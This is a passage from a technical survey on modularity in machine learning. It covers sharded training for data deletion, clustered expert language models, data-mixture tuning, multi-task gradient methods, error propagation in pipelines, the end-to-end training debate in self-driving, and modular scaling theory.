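If a company has to retrain about 8 of 20 shards, retraining is about 2.5 times faster than starting again, compared with 20 times faster if it retrains only one. With 60 deletions, it has to retrain 19 of the 20 shards on average. This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues, who state that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three deletion requests per shard.

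The experiments used 20 shards of 50 slices each on three datasets. The table's values for the expected number of shards and the speed-up from sharding alone are calculated from the formula above. Slicing probably accounts for most of the remaining speed-up.

| Dataset | Deletions | Expected shards to retrain | Speed-up from sharding alone | Reported speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
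| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 4.63 | Under 2 points |
| SVHN (house-number images) | 18 | 12.1 | 1.7 | 2.45 | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 39 | 17.3 | 1.2 | 1.36 | 19.45 points (top-5) |

Sharding lowers accuracy on ImageNet because the shards are too small for the task. Each shard has about 3,000 images per class for SVHN but only 64 for ImageNet. Averaging the models' scores instead of counting votes narrowed the average ImageNet accuracy gap from 16.14 to 11.77 points. Pretraining helped more. When a model pretrained on ImageNet was then trained on ten shards of CIFAR-100, another image dataset, the top-5 accuracy gap was under 1 point. But the pretraining data isn't divided into shards, so SISA doesn't reduce the compute needed to remove an image's influence from the pretrained model.

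A company sometimes knows which users are likely to ask for their data to be deleted. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated users from three countries with different request rates and grouped those most likely to ask into a few small shards. This reduced the expected amount of retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. They caution that people whom a model treats unfairly may be the most likely to leave, and that grouping them could make its predictions less fair.

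Later work found limits to random shards and voting. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists simultaneous deletion requests across several shards as a weakness of SISA. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to add up the shard models' estimates instead of taking a majority vote, because voting makes no sense for models that estimate how many records match a query. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts the method to deleting an entire class, where random shards would help little because a large class has samples in every shard.

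Near-duplicates also defeat sharding, but less visibly. Suppose a slightly edited repost of a user's review is in another shard. Deleting the original and retraining its model meets the formal definition, but another model has still learned from almost the same text. If each of ten deleted samples has one near-copy in a random shard, deleting the copies too means the company has to retrain about 13 shards instead of 8. It can avoid this by removing near-duplicates beforehand or keeping them in the same shard. Augmented copies should also stay with their original. Near-copies of test data should be kept out of the training groups, because they make a model look better than it is.

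### One language model per cluster

In *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) also trained one model per group, but they wanted each model to specialise. Their method, c-BTM (Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge), represents each document by its word counts, giving less weight to words that are common across documents. It then sorts the documents into clusters using a version of *k*-means that keeps the clusters equal in size while learning them. The researchers copied an existing 1.3-billion-parameter language model once per cluster and trained each copy, or expert, on its own cluster, with no communication between the experts.

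To predict the next word, the system compares the text so far with the centre of every cluster and averages the experts' predictions *p*ⱼ:

*p*(next word) = Σ *w*ⱼ *p*ⱼ(next word), with *w*ⱼ proportional to exp(−*d*ⱼ²/*T*)

Here *d*ⱼ is the distance to centre *j*, and the weights add up to 1. The constant *T*, usually set to 0.1, controls how strongly the nearest experts dominate. At that value, two experts with squared distances of 0.1 and 0.2 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Each training example therefore goes to only one expert, but in use all the experts contribute according to their weights. An operator can save computation by running only the nearest few.

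The best number of clusters grew with the amount of training data, reaching 16 for both web text and academic papers at the largest budget, 168 billion tokens. Using the nearest four of its 16 experts, the system predicted web text as well as a single model of 6.7 billion parameters trained with 3.5 times as much computation. On six text-classification tasks, four experts averaged 68.8%, close to the larger model's 69.0%, but the nearest expert alone averaged 65.4%, slightly below the 66.2% of a single small model trained on all the data.

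Gururangan and colleagues also trained models on random clusters, and these did worse than a single model trained on all the data, so averaging several models cannot explain the gain. SISA relies on random shards because every model votes on the whole task and so must be trained on a representative sample of it. The two methods train and combine their models in similar ways but need opposite groupings of the data, which supports von Luxburg and colleagues' argument.

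Dropping the requirement that clusters be equal in size made little difference with 8 clusters but hurt performance with 32, where some clusters became very small. The clusters only partly matched human labels. Most environmental science papers fell into one cluster, while computer science papers were spread over several. In a test on another corpus, experts trained on clusters did slightly better than experts trained on labelled sources.

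### Sorting the web by topic and format

Most recent work on dividing text trains a single model and uses the groups to set the mixture, the share of training text that comes from each group. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) states the aim as

**k**\* = arg min *L*_val(θ(**k**))

where **k** is a list of shares that add up to 1, θ(**k**) stands for the parameters after training on that mixture, and *L*_val is the loss on held-out data. Solving this directly would take a full training run for every candidate. Researchers instead train many small proxy models on different mixtures, fit a regression that predicts performance from the shares, and pick the mixture with the best prediction.

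Wettig and colleagues applied this to 200 billion tokens of web text in a project called WebOrganizer. They drafted categories from existing web directories, had a large language model sort sample pages, and revised the categories where its labels were uncertain. They settled on 24 topics, such as health, and 24 formats, such as tutorials. Two small classifiers, trained to reproduce the large model's labels, then labelled the whole corpus.

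Topic and format were nearly independent, with a normalised mutual information of 0.10 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When Wettig and colleagues clustered the same pages by embedding, the clusters scored 0.46 against topic but only 0.13 against format, and using 576 clusters barely changed these scores. Clustering alone would have missed format, a useful distinction that people could name, although they acknowledge that many other taxonomies would be equally valid.

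For each way of grouping the pages, the researchers trained 512 proxy models, used them to tune mixtures for two tests, and trained models of 1 billion parameters on these mixtures. The mixtures for MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, gave more weight to science pages, while those for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, gave more weight to hobbies and tutorials. Average accuracy on nine tests rose from 51.6% with the corpus's natural proportions to 53.2% when pages were grouped by cluster, 53.4% by format and 53.7% by topic. Multiplying the topic shares by the format shares raised it to 54.6% and avoided a search over all 576 pairs of topic and format.

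A mixture sets only the size of each group, while a quality filter scores individual pages. Training on pages chosen by one such filter, FineWeb-Edu, reached 54.2%, and combining the filter with the topic and format mixture reached 56.2%. Wettig and colleagues also matched each filter's group proportions but picked pages at random within each group. This recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain but only 35% of another filter's, so the value of choosing individual pages depends heavily on the filter.

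Finer groups take more compute to tune. Chen and colleagues, who developed Olmix while building the open language model Olmo 3, found that the number of proxies needed grows linearly with the number of groups. By default, they use 3(*m* + 1) proxies for *m* groups, which is 75 for 24 groups and 867 for 288.

In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) used WebOrganizer's 24 topics and also 288 of its topic–format pairs. They found that earlier methods fail on the finer division because of how those methods choose the proxies' mixtures. Limits on repetition rule out most uneven mixtures, and the remaining ones are so alike that the proxies' results give little information about any single group. For one proxy, LinMix puts the groups in random order and fills each to its limit until the budget runs out. For the next, it reverses the order. Almost every group is then either at its limit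 or absent, so a simple linear regression can estimate what each one contributes.

The table shows the accuracy of models with 1 billion parameters on ARC, a set of science questions, and on HellaSwag. RegMix is the method that Wettig and colleagues adapted.

| Mixture | ARC, 24 groups | ARC, 288 groups | HellaSwag, 24 groups | HellaSwag, 288 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 43.7% | 43.6% | 54.3% | 54.1% |
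| RegMix | 49.6% | 44.9% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Olmix | 48.6% | 43.5% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| LinMix | 51.0% | 51.1% | 56.8% | 61.5% |

With LinMix, the finer division helped on HellaSwag and made no difference on ARC. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the proxies for 288 groups were also larger and more numerous, so some of the HellaSwag gain may not come from the finer division.

Training the proxies can take more computation than training the final model. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. By that measure, the 1,024 proxies for 288 groups, each with 60 million parameters and trained on 2 billion tokens, took almost four times as much computation as one final model. That much computation is justified only if the mixture will be used to train a much larger model or several models. The evidence that results from small proxies carry over to larger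 models is encouraging but limited. A regression fitted to proxies with 30 million parameters ranked mixtures almost correctly for models with 100 million.

Developers also keep adding and revising datasets, so old mixtures go out of date. Chen and colleagues freeze the relative shares of the unchanged groups and recompute only their total share and the shares of the changed groups. Over five updates that ended with 64 groups, this took 74% fewer proxies than starting over each time and kept 95% of the benefit. The method works best when an update barely shifts the ideal proportions among the unchanged groups, and when changed and unchanged groups affect different tasks. These conditions are close to Simon's near-decomposability.

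## Dividing the task and its objective function

A designer can divide the task as well as the data, giving each sub-task its own objective. Grouping the data alone doesn't change the task, so a model trained on web text grouped into 24 topics still learns a single task, predicting the next word.

### Parallel and sequential sub-tasks

Sub-tasks are parallel if none of them depends on another's result, and sequential if they have to run in a fixed order. Like other modules, they can be similar or dissimilar.

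A designer can divide handwritten digit recognition into ten similar sub-tasks, each a yes-or-no question such as "Is this a 7?" with its own binary classifier. This is useful when the classes change often, because a new class needs only one new classifier. Some researchers extract such classifiers from a network that already recognises all the classes. The designer still has to combine the outputs. Two classifiers may both output "yes", and if they were trained separately, a score of 0.8 from one may be weaker evidence than 0.7 from the other.

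Dividing a task into dissimilar parts usually takes knowledge of the subject. Sun and Guyon give the example of reading Amharic, an Ethiopian language whose characters each combine a consonant with a vowel. With 33 consonants and 7 vowels, a single classifier has to choose among 231 characters. The task can instead be divided between one classifier for the consonants and another for the vowels. Every training image of a consonant then helps with all seven characters that contain it.

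Reading text in photographs, the earlier example, is sequential because the system must find the words before it can recognise them. If the text may be in several scripts, an extra stage identifies each word's script and passes the word to the recogniser for that script.

Many tasks mix the two kinds. To read an Amharic street sign, a system might find the words, cut them into characters, classify each character's consonant and vowel at the same time, and join the results. If we draw an arrow from each sub-task to those that use its result, we get a directed acyclic graph, in which no path of arrows leads back to its start.

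### Weighted sums and nested functions

Parallel sub-tasks usually give an objective that is a weighted sum of losses:

*F*(θ) = *w*₁*L*₁(θ) + *w*₂*L*₂(θ) + … + *w*ₖ*L*ₖ(θ)

The loss weights have to correct for differences in units as well as reflect the importance of each task. Suppose a network predicts both the price of a house and the number of days until it sells. Measuring prices in euros instead of thousands of euros multiplies the squared price error by a million, and if the loss weights stayed the same, the network would learn almost nothing about predicting the number of days.

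A pipeline gives nested functions. With three stages, an input *x* and a correct final answer *y*,

*F* = *L*(*f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁(*x*))), *y*)

End-to-end training applies gradient descent to this whole expression. If *z*ᵢ is the output of stage *i*, the slope for the parameters of the first stage is

∂*F*/∂θ₁ = ∂*L*/∂*z*₃ · ∂*z*₃/∂*z*₂ · ∂*z*₂/∂*z*₁ · ∂*z*₁/∂θ₁

so the first stage's update depends on the current state of every later stage. It also requires every stage to be differentiable. The alternative is to give each stage its own loss, which requires correct answers for the intermediate results, such as boxes that people have drawn around the words in each photograph. Designers can combine the two by adding the intermediate losses to *F* with weights of their own.

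### One task, one network or several

Dividing the task is different from dividing the network that solves it, because the objective specifies what counts as success, while the architecture determines how the system computes its answers. A single network with two outputs can learn Amharic consonants and vowels together, which divides the objective but shares most of the parameters. Conversely, a mixture of experts divides the network but may train all its experts on one loss.

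Designers often intend each module to handle one sub-task. But end-to-end training does not enforce this, as Glasmachers (2017) points out in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*. A module labelled "vision" may end up doing part of the planning. If each module has its own loss, training at least optimizes it for its intended sub-task.

### When two losses share parameters

If sub-tasks share parameters, a step that helps one may harm another. Suppose two tasks share two parameters, and their gradients (the slopes of each task's loss along those parameters) are *g*₁ = (1, 0) and *g*₂ = (−2, 1). The plain sum is (−1, 1).

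For a small step, each loss falls by about η times the inner product of its own gradient with the combined gradient. The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For the first task, the inner product is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −1, so the loss rises. For the second, it is (−2) × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 3, so the loss falls.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a correction called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative. PCGrad then removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

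*g*₁′ = *g*₁ − (*g*₁·*g*₂ / |*g*₂|²) *g*₂ = (1, 0) + (2/5)(−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4)

*g*₂′ = *g*₂ − (*g*₂·*g*₁ / |*g*₁|²) *g*₁ = (−2, 1) + 2(1, 0) = (0, 1)

The corrected gradients add up to (0.2, 1.4), which improves both tasks:

| Combined gradient | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, (−1, 1) | +1.0η | −3.0η | −2.0η |
| PCGrad, (0.2, 1.4) | −0.2η | −1.0η | −1.2η |

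Both steps are equally long, and the plain sum lowers the total loss faster. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that conflict between gradients is therefore not harmful in itself. They argue that it becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. Estimates based on the slopes then overstate the gain on the task with the larger gradient and understate the harm to the other.

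In simulated robot tests, a single network trained with PCGrad learned every task in a set of ten and about 70% of the tasks in a set of 50, while networks trained without it learned less than half of each set. Separate networks for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples for the first set and 15 million more for the second.

### Projection methods against plain weights

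In the example, PCGrad's step equals 3*g*₁ + 1.4*g*₂. With two tasks, its step is always a weighted sum of the original gradients, and PCGrad recomputes the weights each time. An alternative is to choose good weights once and keep them fixed.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for PCGrad and several similar methods by looking at which trade-offs each could reach. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution lowers one task's loss without raising another's. Minimising a weighted sum of the losses with positive weights always gives such a solution. If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), each Pareto-optimal solution can be reached with some choice of weights.

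Neural network losses aren't convex, so fixed weights could in principle miss good compromises. Suppose the only possible pairs of losses are (0, 4), (4, 0) and (2.5, 2.5). The last is Pareto optimal, but no weights that add up to 1 select it, because its weighted sum is always 2.5 and at least one of the others always has a sum of 2 or less.

Xin and colleagues found no sign of this problem in practice. They trained networks to translate English into two languages at once, and every specialised method ended up on the trade-off curve that fixed weights also reached. In most runs, the methods' implied weights barely moved during training. The methods also slowed training from about 12 steps a second to about 5, because they computed a separate gradient for each task. Training a larger model with fixed weights for the same time improved translation into both languages.

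A separate study by Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022), found that no specialised method consistently beat the unweighted sum of task losses once they added standard techniques against overfitting. Their experiments included reinforcement learning, the setting of PCGrad's robot results. They suggest that the specialised methods may work partly because they also reduce overfitting.

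Some of the newer methods do better in a more recent comparison. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning*, trained image networks on several tasks at once, such as estimating depth and finding edges. The table gives the average change in performance relative to training a separate network for each task. FairGrad, a later method, treats the choice of step as a fair allocation problem.

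| Method | Indoor scenes, small network | Indoor scenes, larger network | Varied photographs, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −2.93% | −0.22% | −4.04% |
| PCGrad | −2.90% | +0.67% | −3.41% |
| Weights found by search | −0.15% | +0.60% | −2.64% |
| FairGrad | +0.59% | +0.76% | −3.12% |

PCGrad made almost no difference to the small network on indoor scenes, but did slightly better than loss weights found by search on the larger one. Searching for weights gave the most consistent results, though it takes many training runs. Guo and colleagues also found that imbalance between tasks correlated with the size of the gradients, not the angle between them. Scaling each loss to even out the gradient sizes worked about as well as the search, with much less computation.

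This helps explain why PCGrad often changes little. If two gradients are almost at right angles, PCGrad has hardly anything to project away, and *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) notes that it then leaves any difference in size untouched. Conflict may also be rare. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured gradients while training language models of up to 1 billion parameters on several languages or kinds of text. They seldom found a cosine similarity below −0.1, where −1 means exactly opposed, and PCGrad did about as well as plain mixing.

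PCGrad's guarantee of improving both tasks can also fail in practice. With three or more tasks, correcting a gradient for one conflict can create another, and *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives a case in which the final step still worsens a task. Momentum can break the guarantee even with two tasks, because most training follows a running average of recent gradients, often with a weight of only 0.1 on the newest. If the average so far is (−1, 1), averaging in the corrected gradient (0.2, 1.4) at that weight gives (−0.88, 1.04), which still harms the first task.

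Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in real training in *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning*. Removing momentum does not always help. In their tests, it improved all four multi-task methods with the common optimiser Adam, but made all four much worse with a newer one, Muon.

A designer should therefore start with a weighted sum of the losses, put them on comparable scales, and measure their gradients before using extra computation to correct the gradients' directions.

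### Errors along a chain

Pipelines have a different weakness. If a task has five stages, each right 95% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

For the final answer to be right 95% of the time, each stage would have to be right about 99% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to parallel sub-tasks if all of them must be right for the answer to be right, as with an Amharic consonant and its vowel.

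The system's accuracy depends on whether its stages fail on the same inputs. If each of the five stages is 95% accurate, the system is right 95% of the time when they all fail on the same inputs, but only 75% of the time when no two fail on the same input. Testing each stage separately can't distinguish these cases. It may also overestimate the accuracy of the later stages, because a recogniser that is 95% accurate on words cropped by hand may do worse on the crops it gets from the word finder.

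The interface can cause errors too. Suppose a character classifier gives a 55% chance that a mark is the letter O and a 45% chance that it is a zero. If it passes on only its best guess, the next stage receives an O, even if the surrounding digits make it obvious that the mark is part of a house number. Passing on both probabilities would keep zero available as an answer.

Separate losses can make this worse by rewarding the wrong thing. A word finder trained to match hand-drawn boxes is penalised very little for trimming the tail off a "g", but the recogniser may then read an "o". In end-to-end training, the mistake raises the final loss, so the word finder can learn to leave a wider margin without anyone having to anticipate the problem or label the ideal margin.

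### The dispute over end-to-end training

Despite these advantages, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, argued against end-to-end training for self-driving cars in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. They started from the number of examples needed just to check a finished system. If a system fails once in a billion cases, testers need on the order of a billion cases to distinguish it from one that fails twice as often.

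A division into meaningful parts can reduce this number if an accident requires several faults at once. Suppose a car hits another vehicle only if three detection systems all miss it. Let *p*ₜ be the chance that system *t* misses, and suppose that earlier misses raise this chance by at most a factor *c*. Then

P(all three miss) ≤ *c*³ *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃

If each *p*ₜ is one in a million and *c* = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, about 23 million examples with no misses would establish all three values of *p*ₜ with 99% confidence. Checking the combined failure rate directly would take around 10¹⁸ examples.

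The mathematics is sound, but the saving comes from redundancy, which many modular systems lack. In an ordinary pipeline, one fault spoils the result, so the chances of failure add up instead of multiplying. The bound also depends heavily on *c*. If fog blinds the camera and the radar together, so that the radar misses half of the vehicles that the camera misses, *c* is 500,000 and the second sensor only halves the risk. To rule this out, testers would have to run the tests for rare joint failures that the argument was meant to avoid.

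Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the car almost never fails while all its modules are working. They give a tyre explosion as an exception, but a hazard for which nobody built a module is another.

Glasmachers' objection concerns training. He built chains of identical small modules, each of which had to pass one of ten symbols through a layer of four neurons and reproduce it. One module was easy to train, but each extra module multiplied the training time by roughly ten. With five modules, eight of ten runs failed to finish within a billion gradient computations. He then put four of these modules on top of a network that could recognise handwritten digits with about 99.3% accuracy, and the whole system learned nothing when trained end-to-end from scratch.

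The failure occurs because, by the chain rule, the first module's gradient passes through all the later modules. While those are untrained, the gradient carries little useful information about what the first module should do.

In another experiment, a simulated robot had to plan five moves. One module learned to predict the effects of moves and another learned to choose them. Training them together worked in only 47 of 100 runs. In the rest, the robot settled on turning on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. Each module learned easily if the other was already correct, so training the predictor first, on random moves, would have been enough.

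Glasmachers calls these examples "somewhat contrived" and does not claim to have a general replacement for end-to-end training. His stacked modules also lacked skip connections, which modern networks use to carry signals past a block of layers and which make long chains much easier to train. The planning experiment remains more relevant because each module's training data or goal depends on the other module, a problem that skip connections don't address.

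Later theory supports a more modest advantage for labelled intermediate steps when a model applies the same learned step *T* times. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) finds that if every step is labelled, the number of examples needed does not grow with *T*, provided the possible steps are of limited complexity. If only the final answers are labelled, the number grows at most in proportion to *T*, and *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites problems for which it grows that fast.

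In exceptional cases, a whole task is easier to learn than its individual steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs steps that are hard to learn individually but always give the same final answer when applied twice, so a learner who needs only that answer needs no examples.

### Driving in 2025 and 2026

The robotaxi company Waymo now uses elements of both approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with two parallel encoders. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and the other is a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle. Both encoders feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car.

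The components of Waymo's model exchange learned embeddings, so the interface between them is not limited to categories that engineers chose in advance. Gradients flow through the whole model. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road in a structured form that other software can check. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* emphasises that Waymo's system, like Tesla's, is trained end to end.

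Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that checks each proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws before the car follows it. It says the industry's earlier approach, with separate modules for jobs such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights, became "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. Waymo moved to fewer, larger models but rejects a single network from pixels to steering, because such a network's failures would be hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, made a similar criticism of competitors in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

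The checking layer has the structure required for Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument, because an accident of the relevant kind happens only if the model proposes a dangerous path and the layer fails to reject it. If the model proposed a dangerous path once in a million decisions and the layer missed one in a thousand of those, a dangerous path would get through once in a billion decisions. But the model and the layer may fail together. Waymo says that the model's structured outputs help with safety checks, so if the model fails to detect a pedestrian, the layer may lack the information it needs to reject the path.

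These documents are good evidence of how one leading developer builds its system, but weaker evidence that the design is best. Waymo has a commercial interest in the comparison with its rivals. It reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure is for the whole system, including its sensors and maps. Neither document compares the same car with and without end-to-end training or the checking layer.

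### Tracing a failure to one stage

When a system fails, engineers or a learning algorithm must decide which part to change. This problem, called credit assignment, is especially hard in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards that may arrive only after a long series of decisions.

Sun and Guyon give the example of a factory that buys raw material, forges it into parts and assembles them. If the product fails because the material was bad, only the purchasing stage needs to change. In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang and colleagues (2021) treat this kind of independence as a form of modularity in its own right, which requires that feedback can correct one decision without changing the others.

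Ordinary end-to-end training can make a correct stage wrong while improving the system's overall output. Suppose one stage counts the crates in a delivery, another estimates the price per crate, and the system multiplies the two to get the bill. The delivery has 2 crates at a price of 3 each, so the correct bill is 6. The system counts the crates correctly but estimates a price of 2, so its bill is 4. With the loss (count × price − 6)², the slope is −8 for both numbers. If training could adjust them directly, a step with a learning rate of 0.05 would raise both to 2.4. The bill would improve to 5.76, but the count would now be wrong.

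The designer could prevent this by training the counting stage only on a separate loss for the count, whose slope is zero when the count is right, and stopping the bill's gradient from reaching that stage. This requires labelled counts, and the counting stage could no longer learn to compensate for the price stage.

Engineers can also trace faults in a finished pipeline by substitution. If a system reads an "OPEN" sign as "OPE", they can replace the word finder's crop with one drawn by hand. If the recogniser then reads "OPEN", a better crop would have prevented the error. The test requires an intermediate output that people can correct. They can draw a box around a word or add a missing pedestrian to a list of objects, but they can't write down the correct embedding.

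Even with a readable interface, engineers may not be able to trace the error to a single module. A recogniser that could handle tight crops would also have read the sign correctly, so they still have to decide how wide a margin the word finder should leave.

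## Judging whether a modular network will need less data

When a task divides into parts, a network with the same division may learn it from fewer examples. For example, suppose a function has eight inputs, each with ten possible levels. A learner that treats every combination as a separate case must learn 100 million answers. But if the function is a sum of four smaller functions of two inputs each, four tables of 100 entries describe it completely, so the learner needs only 400 numbers.

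The count is only illustrative. A monolithic network would need far fewer than 100 million examples, because networks interpolate between similar inputs instead of filling in tables. The count also depends on the learner knowing which inputs belong together. There are 105 ways to split eight inputs into four pairs, and about 655 million ways to split 20 inputs into ten pairs.

A learner with the right four tables can also answer for combinations of inputs that never occurred in training. This ability is called combinatorial generalisation, or by many authors compositional or systematic generalisation. *Modular meta-learning* (2018) describes it as a promising way to handle large numbers of tasks, because a system can add knowledge in modules without forgetting earlier knowledge. A monolithic network may also have this ability, because the term describes the answers a system gives, not how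 the system is built.

### Low-dimensional modules in a high-dimensional task

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, turned the idea into a theory. Their task has an input *x* of *m* numbers and a target that is a sum of *k* modules:

*y*(*x*) = (1/√*k*) Σ *y*ⱼ(*U*ⱼᵀ*x*)

Each *U*ⱼ is a projection that reduces the *m* numbers to *b* numbers, where *b* is small. It might select two of the eight inputs, as in the counting example, or mix all eight into two weighted sums. The modular network has the same form, with its own projections and modules. The monolithic network receives all *m* numbers at once.

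To get exact formulas, Boopathy and colleagues treat the output as linear in the parameters. They also assume that the features those parameters multiply are independent draws from a normal distribution, and that training finds the smallest parameters that fit the data. In their model, the complexity of a general target grows exponentially with *m*. A monolithic model with *p* parameters leaves out this share of the target's variance:

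(*p* + 1)^(−1/Ω^*m*)

The constant Ω sets how fast complexity grows, and a fit to real networks gave 1.57. At that value, a network with 1,000 parameters has a share of about 6% for two input dimensions and 89% for nine. For a matching modular network, *b* replaces *m* in the formula, so if each module receives two numbers, the share stays at 6% however many inputs the task has. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the input dimension for monolithic networks but does not depend on it for matching modular ones.

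The second half of this conclusion is a little too strong. It holds when there are more training values than parameters, and the parameters include the entries of the projections, whose number rises with *m*. The amount of data must therefore still grow at least in proportion to *m*, though proportional growth is far slower than exponential growth. Much of the advantage also comes from assuming that a module with *b* inputs is only as complex as a *b*-dimensional task. That is reasonable if the network's projections match those of the task, but the theory doesn't show that training will find matching projections.

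### Finding the projections

Boopathy and colleagues therefore designed a learning rule that searches for good projections before the main training starts. It scores each candidate projection by *y*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y*, where lower is better. Here *y* lists the training answers, and *K* is a table of how similar the training inputs are to one another under that projection.

Suppose two training inputs have a similarity of *s*, where 1 means identical. If their answers are 1 and −1, the score is 2/(1 − *s*), which is 20 at a similarity of 0.9 and 2.2 at 0.1. If both answers are 1, the score is 2/(1 + *s*), which is 1.05 at a similarity of 0.9 and 1.8 at 0.1. Lower scores are better, so the rule favours projections that separate inputs with different answers and bring together inputs with the same answer. It lowers the score by gradient descent, starting afresh for each module, and then all the parameters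 train on the task as usual.

The researchers tested the learning rule on sums of sine waves, in which each module depends on the input's position along one direction. A modular network that started from random projections needed more samples than a monolithic network, even though its structure matched the task. A modular network that used the learning rule needed fewer samples than either of them.

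The table gives results for two other tests. In a nonlinear version of the sine-wave task, each module depends on the input's distance from some point. In Compositional CIFAR-10, the network receives six small photographs joined into one list of numbers and must name the class of each. The combinations of classes used for testing never occurred in training.

| Network | Nonlinear sine waves (test loss) | Compositional CIFAR-10 (accuracy) |
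|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 1.302 | 42.56% |
| Modular, random start | 0.555 | 45.26% |
| Modular, with the learning rule | 0.393 | 49.90% |

On the sine waves, the modular structure accounts for most of the gain. The further gain from the learning rule is about as large as its standard error over five trials, so it could be chance. On the photographs, the rule clearly helped, but all three networks scored within a point of their results on the ordinary test, which allowed repeated combinations. The monolithic network was worse at recognising photographs in general, and new combinations were not especially hard for it.

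The designers also gave all the modules in the photograph test the same weights, because every module has the same job. Few real tasks allow this simplification. Contrary to the theory, the modular networks still needed more data as the input dimension rose, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training them.

### The same modules in a tree and in a chain

A neural module network answers each question by assembling small modules into a network suited to it. For "Is there an A left of a B?", it might use one module to find the A, another to find the B, and a third to compare their positions.

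In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested such networks on images of five scattered letters and digits. The 36 characters and four spatial relations allow 5,040 questions about two different characters. In the hardest version, training paired each first character with only one second character, which left 144 questions for training and 4,896 for testing. The training set always had a million examples, so harder versions had more images per question.

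Bahdanau and colleagues connected three modules in two ways. In the tree, the two character modules each process the image, and the relation module receives both results. In the chain, the image goes through the module for the first character, then the one for the second, then the relation module. On the hardest version of the task, the tree was almost perfect. The chain did barely better than guessing, although it learned the task easily when training included every question.

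The likely reason is that in the hardest version, the first character in a question always predicts the second. In the chain, the second module receives the first one's output and can learn to rely on this coincidence, while the tree keeps the two modules separate. FiLM and MAC, two networks for visual questions that need less knowledge of the task, had error rates between those of the tree and the chain. FiLM got 34.73% of answers wrong and MAC averaged 13.67%, though MAC's runs varied widely and three of the 15 were almost faultless.

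The researchers then tried to have the network learn the layout. The network started with a set probability of using the tree, which training could raise or lower. When that probability started at 90%, errors on the hardest version stayed below 0.5%. When it started at 10%, the network did not learn to use the tree, and errors reached 32% with one type of module and 48% with another. Even 10% is a high starting probability for a realistic task, which has far more than two possible layouts.

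In another experiment, they fixed the tree but let each module learn which word of the question to attend to. The table compares the errors with MAC's.

| Second characters per first character in training | Tree with learned attention | MAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.19% | 13.67% |
| 2 | 2.82% | 9.21% |
| 18 | 0.16% | 0.53% |

With only one partner for each character, the tree that had to learn its attention did worse than MAC. When a second partner was added, nine of its ten runs were almost perfect. More varied data can therefore make up for some of the structure a designer leaves out, even when the number of examples stays the same. If the data are not varied enough, learned modules tend to become coupled, and *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) cites evidence that only strong additional constraints in training prevent this.

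### Learned routing against the true rule

Many modular networks have a fixed layout and a router that sets how much each module contributes to the answer. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) examines how much depends on the router, using about 20,000 models trained on artificial tasks with 2 to 32 rules. In the simplest tasks, each example consists of two numbers and a code for the rule that applies to them. One rule might be 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ and another *x*₁ − 3*x*₂.

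The researchers compared a monolithic network with three modular ones, each with as many modules as there were rules. In the first modular network, a router received the whole example, and in the second, the router received only the code. In the third, the researchers assigned one module to each rule.

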